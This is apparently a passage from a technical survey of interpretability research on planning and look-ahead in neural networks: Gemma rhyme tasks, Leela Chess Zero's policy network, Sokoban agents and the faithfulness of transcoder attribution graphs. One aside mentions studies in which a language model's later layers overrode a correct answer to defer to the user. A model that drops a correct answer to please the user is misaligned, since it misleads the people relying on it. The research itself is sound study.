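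### Base and instruction-tuned Gemma

Nainani and colleagues gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. (The instruction-tuned model's perfect score is uninformative here because the researchers chose the tasks from those it had solved.) If the label were unrelated to difficulty, there would be only about a 1% chance that all six failures were planning tasks. But the planning tasks might be harder for reasons unrelated to planning.

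On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for both "2" and "-", and it wrote a wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). Suppressing the "-" features made it write the correct one. On the largest-number task, the base model worked toward "max" and never sorted the digits. Suppressing the "sort" features in the instruction-tuned model produced the same mistake.

They conclude that the ability to plan comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning helps a model choose among plans. Given the doubts about the tetrahedral example, this conclusion rests on few cases, but Hanna and Ameisen's results on "an" in base models also suggest it.

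### Plans the criteria could miss

The tests above can accept features that aren't plans. They can also reject real ones, which matters for the verdict on the carrot couplet.

The first criterion requires a feature to promote the later token directly. Qwen-3's route to "an" starts with general accounting features, which might promote other words, or none in particular, while still activating the features that lead to "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen's rule would identify these general features by the texts that activate them, but Nainani and colleagues' rule could miss them. Nainani and colleagues' rule would also miss a plan for a sound, or for a method such as recursion, that no single token expresses.

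Plans for tokens that already occur in the prompt are classified as "can't say". This excludes many cases in code, because the tests and the function's first line contain most of the names and symbols the answer will need. In one case, suppressing features for "for" changed the program, but "for" was in the prompt, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the features reflected a plan or attention to an earlier word. In another, the token wasn't in the prompt, but suppressing its features made the model output line after line of quotation marks.

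The requirement that the next token must change is also strict. A model might select "habit" at the line break and still begin the next line with "A", since "A" can open a line with almost any ending. The plan would then fail the test at "A" and could pass only at a later word that depended on it. Nainani and colleagues checked every later word, which reduces this problem. The test could still miss a plan stored in several places, because the pipeline steers one layer and position at a time and a second copy elsewhere could restore the target.

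Some of the computation may never appear as features. The GemmaScope autoencoders cover only MLP outputs. They were also trained on the base model, and Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may fit the instruction-tuned model less well. The Neuronpedia review warns of a related problem with transcoders, whose unexplained error terms are often so prevalent that researchers can't trace the important circuits.

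## Look-ahead in networks that play chess and Sokoban

The experiments on rhymes and articles tested whether a language model represents a later word, but not whether it looks ahead by working out what would follow from choosing one word over another. Look-ahead is easier to study in games. A chess puzzle has a known best line of play, so researchers can say in advance which future moves a network should represent if it looks ahead, then check whether changing those representations changes its next move.

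### Leela's policy network

The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure outside the network that tries out sequences of moves and mostly explores the promising ones. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the search and studied only the policy network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. It does this in a single forward pass, so any look-ahead has to happen inside that pass. A bot that uses a slightly smaller version of this network without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

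The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Its positions are the 64 squares of the board instead of text tokens, and each square has its own residual stream. The network has no causal mask, so every square can attend to every other. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also represent *future* moves on the squares those moves involve.

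*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela learns. The engine plays games against itself using tree search, and for each position it records the share of search visits that went to each possible move. The policy network then learns to match those shares. If the search spent 700 of 1,000 visits on a knight move, the network's target for that move is 0.7. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting, in one pass, the result of a search that looked many moves ahead.

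### Hard puzzles and altered boards

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the solver's second. They kept a puzzle only if it met these conditions:

- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of the solver's moves more than 10%.
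- Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which made the reply fairly predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move gives away a piece, so it makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

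Activation patching also needs a second board to take activations from. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept the boards on which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% but the weaker network rated that move almost as highly as before. From these they chose the board that changed the weaker network's output least. The alteration therefore strongly affects Leela's choice for a reason that the weaker network mostly doesn't detect.

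### Patching the third move's target square

The researchers ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activation at one square and one layer with the activation from the altered board. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, where a move with probability p has log odds of ln(p / (1 − p)). The table shows the average effects in layer 10, converted to probabilities using two example starting probabilities.

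| Square patched | Fall in log odds | A move at 50% drops to | A move at 90% drops to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the third move | 1.88 | 13% | 58% |
| Strongest other square | 0.55 | 37% | 84% |

The second row leaves out the altered square and the target of the first move, which obviously matter. The comparison is still demanding because, for each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares and averaged these maxima, whereas the best line fixed the third move's square in advance.

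The square where patching has the most effect also changes with depth. In the example, it is the altered square in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. We'd expect this order if the network first takes in the board, then works out the rook move, then uses it to choose the knight move.

The opponent's reply has no comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the solver's first move look any worse.

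### A single attention weight

If the rook move is the reason for the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues looked for the route by patching each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

A head's attention pattern has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much each square attends to every square. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one for the first move's target square attending to the third move's target square. In the example, this is the weight for g6 attending to h4.

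The researchers then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so the large effect of deleting one is good evidence that the network uses this connection. But most puzzles showed a smaller effect, so the network must often rely on other routes.

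Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. This is the chess counterpart of backward planning.

### What a piece could do after it moves

Look-ahead also involves the consequences of the future move. Many of Leela's attention heads have patterns that resemble the legal moves of one kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move would put a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook would attack from there.

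To test this, the researchers blocked only the heads that matched the piece making the third move from reading that move's target square. They left the connection between the piece's starting square and its target in place so that the network could still process the move itself. They used only puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, because otherwise there might be no consequences left to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

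This is closer to look-ahead than anything in the couplet experiments, because the piece isn't on that square yet and what it could do from there seems to matter. Jenner and colleagues caution that these heads probably also serve many simpler purposes, and say they don't have a full account of how Leela looks ahead.

### A probe for the third move

The researchers also trained a probe to name the third move's target square. They modelled it on the way L12H12 computes its attention. Let h(y) be the activation at square y, and let t₁ be the target of the first move, which the probe receives as given. The probe's probability that the third move lands on y is

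P(y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c ]

where U, V and c are learned, and the softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities. The probe picks the square whose activation best matches the activation at t₁. On puzzles that it hadn't seen in training, it was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela was right 15% of the time.

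The baseline shows that the probe isn't computing the answer itself from the board layout, but not how well the probe would do on a trained network that relied on shallow patterns. Such a network might mark every square from which a piece could give check, which could be a good guess at the third move in a puzzle with a forced line. Training the same probe on the weaker chess network would have been a stricter comparison. The filtering also selected puzzles with predictable lines, so the 92% accuracy doesn't apply to chess positions in general.

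### Solved puzzles and sacrifices

Studying only puzzles that Leela solves is reasonable, because when it fails, nobody knows which line to look for in its activations. A network that solved puzzles purely by recognising patterns could also pass this filter, so the filter doesn't guarantee a finding of look-ahead. But because of the filter, the study can't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, and Jenner and colleagues claim only that it does so in some. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles where a middle layer favours the solution but the final output doesn't, and found similar patterns.

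The large number of sacrifices in the sample is a bigger limitation. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the solver offers a piece and the opponent takes it. In the remaining 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, though most pointed in the same direction. The exception was L12H12, where deleting the single weight had less effect than deleting the other 4,095. This reverses the main result, so the finding about that one attention weight is specific to sacrifices.

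### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) separates the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent captures on the square the solver has just moved to and the third move goes elsewhere; in a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. L12H12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles but mattered less in the other types, and no head mattered much in 123 puzzles. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. In some longer lines without checkmate, a different head, L12H17, was more important.

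Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, and L12H12 sometimes carried information directly from that square to the first move's. The connections that mattered depended mainly on the pattern of captures, and similar patterns had similar effects whether they came early or late in the line. This suggests that the network reuses some of the same mechanisms for looking different numbers of moves ahead.

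The evidence for the seventh move is weak. It comes from 2,200 puzzles that passed looser filters. Patching had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on a randomly initialised network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The count includes both players' turns and the move Leela is about to make, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

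Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play. Search would require Leela to compare lines, so Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. Further filtering left about 600 of the original 4 million puzzles. When he patched the third move's square in one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

This is evidence that Leela processes both lines, and that the later move in each supports its own first move. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares the lines, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move raises the others. The network could score each line separately and compare them only at the output.

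In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down both the MLPs and the attention of a newer version of Leela into features and traced the features behind each candidate move. The pathways for different candidates were largely parallel. In one position where White can give checkmate at once, the network gave the mating move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute this to features that give too much weight to defence. A systematic search would be unlikely to make this mistake, since it would find the checkmate on its first step.

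Cruz says he can't determine whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The two may not be so different here. Leela could have learned hundreds of patterns such as "if the pawn captures on g6, the rook can give mate on h4", and applying one would still mean representing a future move and its consequences, which counts as look-ahead by the definition in the first section. However, the differences between types of puzzle suggest a collection of such mechanisms rather than one general procedure.

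### A Sokoban agent trained without search

Researchers have found similar behaviour in networks whose training targets did not contain the results of a search. Leela's targets did, so it could be looking ahead only because of what those targets contained.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies have an architecture called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). A DRC keeps a grid of activations with one cell per square of the board, updates it several times before each action, and carries it over to the next action. It learns by trial and error guided by rewards (model-free reinforcement learning), with no built-in model of the game and no search program.

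In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They first trained linear probes to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The board-only probes are a better baseline than a randomly initialised network because they measure how much a probe of the same kind can get from the puzzle itself.

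The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes appear to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels the network first represents an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, though their evidence for this consists of examples. They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, and its plans became more accurate during the wait.

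Their causal test used levels with a short route, which the agent takes without intervention, and a long one. The researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route and, at one other square, a direction leading into the long route. A trial succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each kind.

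| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well at changing the agent's route. Their results had standard deviations of over 30 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked quite often. The result for boxes in the third layer is more convincing because random directions almost never had the same effect there. Box routes also matter more, since a level's solution consists mainly of where the boxes go.

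### Prediction, causation and search in Sokoban

That test used simple, handmade levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on standard hard levels. Their probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. When they used it to edit the network's activations, the box moved in the intended direction 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions, excluding pushes that obviously ruined the level.

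A probe for the agent's own movements also predicted them well, with an F1 score of 72%, but using it to edit the activations changed the agent's action as intended only 7.1% of the time. The animal stories showed a similar gap between prediction and causation.

The probe was part of the problem. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's 96 channels directly, without a probe. Each channel holds one number per square, and they found that 59 of the channels store routes. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. Editing the channels for the agent's movements worked 53.2% of the time, while edits based on the earlier probe worked at most 20.7% of the time. The probe had also given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan, so a failed intervention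 may mean that the researchers changed the wrong thing.

To check that the network depends on these channels, the researchers repeatedly erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased the 59 route channels and by 10.5% when they erased the other 37. It still fell by 41.3% when they erased only 37 of the route channels, chosen at random, so the larger number of route channels doesn't explain the difference.

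Because the routes are so easy to read, Taufeeque and colleagues could work out from the network's weights how it builds a plan:

1. The network marks possible pushes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend each marked route a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along a route that runs into an obstacle, which removes it.
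4. Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In a Sokoban level with two equally good routes, the network represented both for a few updates before one representation suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this suppression, both representations stayed active.

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues counted this as search only if the network selects the plan with the highest predicted value, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't. In the later work, researchers found rival routes and a mechanism that selects between them. The network looks ahead and discards routes that fail, but among the rest it tends to choose whichever connects a box to a target first, and doesn't seem to work out what each would earn. Short routes usually connect first, so this is a good rule, but the researchers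 could exploit it to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

### What carries over to language models

Leela, a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2, can choose a move partly because of what would happen two turns later. It does this with a fixed amount of computation and without writing out intermediate steps, so a fixed amount of computation per output doesn't rule out look-ahead. This doesn't refute the next-token-only reading, which is a claim about language models. Jenner and colleagues say their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models.

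One obstacle to extending the Leela results to language models is that Leela's input already includes every square where a future move could land, and attention can run between any two squares. A language model has no positions for words it hasn't written yet. If it represents "rabbit" in advance, it has to do so at a token already in the text, alongside everything else represented there, so researchers can't simply patch the future word's position. The closest language-like case is a prompt that lists all the possible steps, as in the tree task of Brinkmann and colleagues, whose small transformer did trace paths backwards despite a causal mask and next-token training.

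Leela also does not need to keep a plan from one move to the next. It receives each position as a separate input, so it can compute the rook move while choosing the knight move, discard it, and compute it again a turn later. A language model that chooses a rhyme at a line break has to keep that choice available for the rest of the line. The Sokoban network is more like the language model, because it stores its plan from one action to the next.

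The training differs as well. Leela's targets give a probability for every legal move, based on a search that explored where the moves lead. A language model is pretrained on text that a writer may well have planned, but that text doesn't include the alternatives the writer rejected. The Sokoban results show that a network can learn to plan without seeing the output of a search. But that network's rewards depended on finishing the whole puzzle, so a push that ruined the level reduced its later reward. In next-token training, teacher forcing removes such consequences. Reinforcement learning on a language model's own output is closer to the Sokoban case, though it may not produce the same kind of internal planning.

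Jenner and colleagues point out that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Most words in ordinary text don't depend on what the writer will say two sentences later.

### Chess models trained on move text

A language model that learned chess only from written records of games avoids several of these differences, because it produces moves token by token, under a causal mask, and isn't given the results of a search. Adam Karvonen studied one such model, Chess-GPT. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) summarises his finding that it represents the board and uses that representation, even though it was trained only on strings of moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) adds that simple probes can read the locations of the pieces from such models, and that the models also estimate the strength of the players.

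The findings from Chess-GPT are about the current board, so they don't establish that a chess model trained on move text looks ahead. Leela receives the board as input, whereas a text-trained model has to reconstruct it from the moves so far. Learning to do this from next-token prediction is impressive, and a model could hardly look ahead without it, but it isn't itself look-ahead. *Mixture of Masters* distinguishes the two, citing Leela for representations of future moves and text-trained models for representations of the board state.

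Looking ahead would also help such a model less than it helps Leela, because the model is trained to predict the moves players made, including their mistakes. According to *Mixture of Masters*, weak or implausible moves earlier in a game lead these models to predict weaker moves afterwards. Finding the best line would lower the loss mainly in games where the players found it too.

Chess notation can be used to test for planning. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses models that write a move such as e2e4 as two tokens, the starting square and then the destination. A sensible choice of starting square depends on where the piece will go, much as the choice of "an" depends on "accountant". If changing a representation of e4 before the model writes "e2" made it choose a different piece to move, that would be backward planning. Look-ahead would require that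 changing a representation of the player's *next* move, after the opponent's reply, altered the move the model writes now.

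## When the chess network finds the right move and plays another

Most of the evidence that Leela looks ahead comes from puzzles it solves. Its mistakes are harder to interpret, because the network may have missed the winning line, or it may have found the line but something else outweighed it. In a study first posted in August 2025, Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of positions in which a middle layer favours the winning move but the final output is a different, usually more cautious move. They argue that look-ahead works normally in these positions and that the last layers override it.

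### Reading a move from each layer

The logit lens applies a model's own output step to a middle-layer activation. This is straightforward in most modern language models because their layers only add to the residual stream. Leela's layers also rescale the stream after each addition, so a middle-layer activation isn't in the form that the output step normally receives.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore keep all the later rescaling steps but set the outputs of the later attention components and MLPs to zero. They then pass the activations on all 64 squares to the part of the network that computes move probabilities. They avoid versions of the logit lens that learn to reproduce the final output, because those would tend to remove the disagreements they want to find.

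To check that these readings were meaningful, the researchers held a tournament between the layers, numbered 0 to 14. Playing the top move earned a rating of 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13. The full network reached 2,268, so the last layer alone added about 600 points.

The move Leela favours can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle that it solves with a knight sacrifice, the early layers favour captures, layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favours a rook move. The sacrifice stays in the lead only from layer 13 onward.

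### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

A *forgotten puzzle* is one where the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched the same Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues, applied the same kind of difficulty filter, and left out puzzles with an immediate checkmate. They also kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves were on the board. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the difficulty filter and that Leela solved.

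Forgetting is less common on easier puzzles. Leela solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the published results imply that in about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures, it found the right move but played another.

The table follows the correct move's probability in four of the published examples.

| Correct move | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output | Leela's top move |
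|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1, forcing mate | 46% | 59% | 88% | 31% | 6% | Queen to c8, 37% |
| Rook takes on g4, winning material | 1% | 88% | 87% | 61% | 12% | Rook to f1, 40% |
| Rook takes on g7, winning the queen | 53% | 83% | 81% | 51% | 32% | King to f1, 53% |
| Queen takes on b1, forcing mate | 63% | 33% | 42% | 57% | 36.0% | Pawn to b5, 36.1% |

The first is a serious blunder, because every move except the queen capture loses. In the second, Leela's choice leads to a roughly level game, according to the chess engine Stockfish. The last counts as forgotten only because the pawn move is ahead by a tenth of a percentage point.

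Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. These ratings come from making each move and running the network again on the new board, where the win is easier to detect, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. On the original board, the value head gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. Both outputs therefore tend to miss the win on the board where Leela chooses its move.

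### Look-ahead in the puzzles Leela gets wrong

In forgotten puzzles, the correct move usually keeps some probability in the final output. If that probability comes from look-ahead, then disrupting look-ahead should reduce it. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the three original experiments:

- **Patching.** Changing the activation at the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. The effect shrank after layer 11, as it does in solved puzzles, while the first move's target square became more important.
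- **Attention.** They deleted the single weight in head L12H12 that connects those two squares. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the first puzzle in the table, it cut the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.
- **Probes.** A probe named the third move correctly in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles and 90% of solved ones. Probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the difference may come from the positions themselves.

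They also tried four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead. Two showed the same pattern as L12H12, and two had no visible effect.

The researchers estimated how often look-ahead was present by comparing the effect of patching the third move's square with that of patching a random square. In 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for this test, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than at least 95% of the random patches.

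These results are good evidence that Leela represents the winning line in most forgotten puzzles and that this representation supports the correct move. They don't show that the representation caused a middle layer to rank the correct move first.

### Right moves for shallow reasons

A middle layer could also favour the correct move by luck or because of a simple preference. About 78% of the solutions begin with a capture and 77% with a check (many do both), and Leela's early layers strongly favour captures. In three of the four examples in the table, the correct move already had about half the probability at layer 0, which is very early for look-ahead. A puzzle qualifies if just one earlier layer chooses the correct move, so some would qualify even in a network that never looked ahead.

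The filter on later moves doesn't exclude this, because it shows only that Leela can continue the winning line once the line has started, which is easier than finding it in advance.

Sandmann and colleagues addressed the problem using 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. They deleted the look-ahead connection in L12H12 and the matching connection in a layer 13 head, then checked again which move ranked first at that layer. The correct move lost first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they instead deleted the strongest other connection in each head. Even this control sometimes changed the result because the correct move often led only narrowly.

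Luck and a bias toward captures therefore can't explain all the forgotten puzzles. But the correct move stayed on top in about two thirds of the cases tested. The researchers think look-ahead information also travels by other routes. Earlier experiments make that plausible, but in some of these puzzles a simpler pattern may have been enough. The test also leaves out the 56% of forgotten puzzles in which the correct move had already lost its lead by layer 13. We shouldn't read 8,648 as the number of times the network found a win by looking ahead and then discarded it.

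### The last layer's preference for quiet moves

Much of the change happens at the end of the network. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first after the last layer's attention step, just before the final MLP. The figure one layer earlier is 44%, so the last attention step apparently promotes the correct move in some puzzles before the MLP demotes it.

In 68.3% of cases, the move that replaces the solution is a quiet one, which neither captures nor gives check. In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safe play that outweighed the result of look-ahead.

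To measure it, they used scores from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine with handwritten formulas for concepts such as king safety and the threats each side faces. If c is one of these scores, a layer's preference for the concept is

Σ p(m) · [c(after move m) − c(before)], summed over the legal moves m

where p(m) is the probability the layer gives to m. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers leaned towards moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

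They then tested whether this preference affects the choice of move. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increases the final output's preference for the concept, and added or subtracted it on all 64 squares. The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats, using a vector half the typical size of an activation at layer 13. They chose this setting on the general set, then applied it to the forgotten puzzles outside that set, and Leela now solved 71.7% of them.

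That figure probably overstates how many solutions the preference had been suppressing. Puzzles reward bold moves, so making any player bolder should help. On the general set, the same setting recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to recover. The gap between the two rates is some evidence that the preference overrides earlier solutions, although puzzles that no layer solves may simply be harder. With this setting, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

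The steering may simply promote checks and captures. Across 31 concepts, steering with those that separated such moves more clearly tended to recover more forgotten puzzles (a correlation of 0.45). But steering against the opponent's threats recovered more puzzles than this trend predicts, by a wider margin than for any other concept.

Steering at layer 2 gives more direct evidence about where the network loses the solution. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability stayed close to its unsteered values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. So steering mostly weakened the demotion of the correct move at the end and did little to strengthen that move earlier.

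The experiments are strong evidence that a preference for caution contributes to the override, but they don't show how the final MLP implements it. Sandmann and colleagues ran these causal tests on only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks.

### A preference that usually helps

Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, so it might prefer the cautious moves because the search would favour them too. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search from the training procedure on every forgotten puzzle. The search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles, so Leela gets these positions wrong by the standard of its own training.

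The researchers think such positions almost certainly never came up in training. A preference for safe moves lowers the training loss in ordinary games, but the network also applies it to rare positions where it fails. Removing the last layer would be a poor remedy because that layer adds 600 rating points. Without it, the network gets the first move right in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full Leela network solves.

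When Leela plays as a complete engine, search corrects most of these errors. It finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions and in 97.8% when limited to 800. This works because search tries the sacrifice and evaluates the resulting board, where the value head is much more accurate.

### Inferring look-ahead from moves, and moves from look-ahead

A missed mate in two doesn't by itself mean that Leela can't look two moves ahead, as the patching and attention results show. Likewise, GPT-4's invalid plans in Blocksworld don't by themselves mean that it can't plan. The smaller Qwen-3 models that can work out the number but write the wrong verb are a slightly different case, because they mostly fail to use that information, whereas Leela uses its look-ahead but gives something else more weight.

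Not every failure is a sign of hidden ability. In the general set, Leela failed about 700 puzzles that no layer solved, and without looking inside the network we couldn't tell these apart from the ones that an earlier layer solved before Leela played a different move.

Researchers also can't reliably predict a network's behaviour just from finding look-ahead inside it. A researcher who had traced the mating line through L12H12 in the first puzzle would expect Leela to capture on f1, but Leela gives that move a probability of only 6%. To predict the move, the researcher would also need to know what competes with look-ahead in the later layers, and how strongly. Similarly, a language model could represent a suitable rhyme at a line break, and this could make the rhyme more likely, but the next line could still end in a different word.

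It is not known whether language models override plans in this way. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a correct answer could be read from a model's middle layers but was overridden in later ones, when the prompt contained false examples or the model deferred to the user. Those studies concern answers to questions, not plans for later words. Sandmann and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning on written reasoning might leave such habits in place, because it can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and a strong enough habit would make that rare. They haven't tested this.

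## How far the methods support the planning claims

In the chess experiments, researchers knew from the puzzle which square to patch. Nobody knows in advance where a language model would store a planned word, so most of the evidence on rhymes depends on tools that researchers built, such as a transcoder's features or an averaged steering vector. These tools can miss part of what the model does, or push it into states it never reaches on its own. The problems differ between experiments, which makes conflicting results harder to compare.

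### How closely the replacement model follows the original

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which uses a transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the replacement matched a small 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder for it, the two models had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. But if a replacement had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the original at each token, it would reproduce a seven-token line less than 1% of the time (0.5^7).

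Error terms close this gap on a single prompt but don't explain it. On an example prompt that continues with "telephone", the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back through features to the words of the prompt. The rest came from error terms. With transcoders that each imitate a single layer, the kind Hanna and Ameisen used on Qwen-3, the researchers could trace 37% for the same prompt.

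Error terms can hide a whole mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with many of its letters scrambled, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal. A planned word could be hidden in the same way if the transcoder has no feature for it. This may have happened in some of the poems where Lindsey and colleagues found no planned words.

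An exact match on one prompt doesn't mean the two models work alike. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees). The discrepancy grew considerably over later layers, and the size of the shift became even less reliable than its direction.

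Predictions about pairs of features were more accurate. Over 20 prompts, the researchers removed one feature from the original model and measured the effect on another. The influence that the graph assigned to the first feature over the second had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A graph therefore seems to show fairly well which features affect which, but it predicts poorly how large an effect will be many layers later.

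Haiku's graphs may be less faithful than the research model's because Haiku's transcoder had a higher reconstruction error (21.7% versus 11.5%).

### A training penalty that favours shortcuts

Cross-layer transcoders, the kind used on Haiku, also have a bias towards short explanations. The training penalty on a feature depends on the length of the vector formed by joining its output weights for all layers. Suppose an early feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Its joined vector has length √4, or 2, while four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Other things being equal, training therefore favours the single early feature, even if the original model computes its answer in four steps.

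Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example of this. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed that features for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the interaction disappeared from the graph. If the original model does use this interaction, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer.

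In the carrot couplet, this kind of bias would be more likely to leave out a real "rabbit" step between the rhyme sound and the output than to add a false one. It is therefore a better reason to distrust a graph that shows no plan than to distrust Haiku's graph, which shows one.

### What fixed attention leaves out

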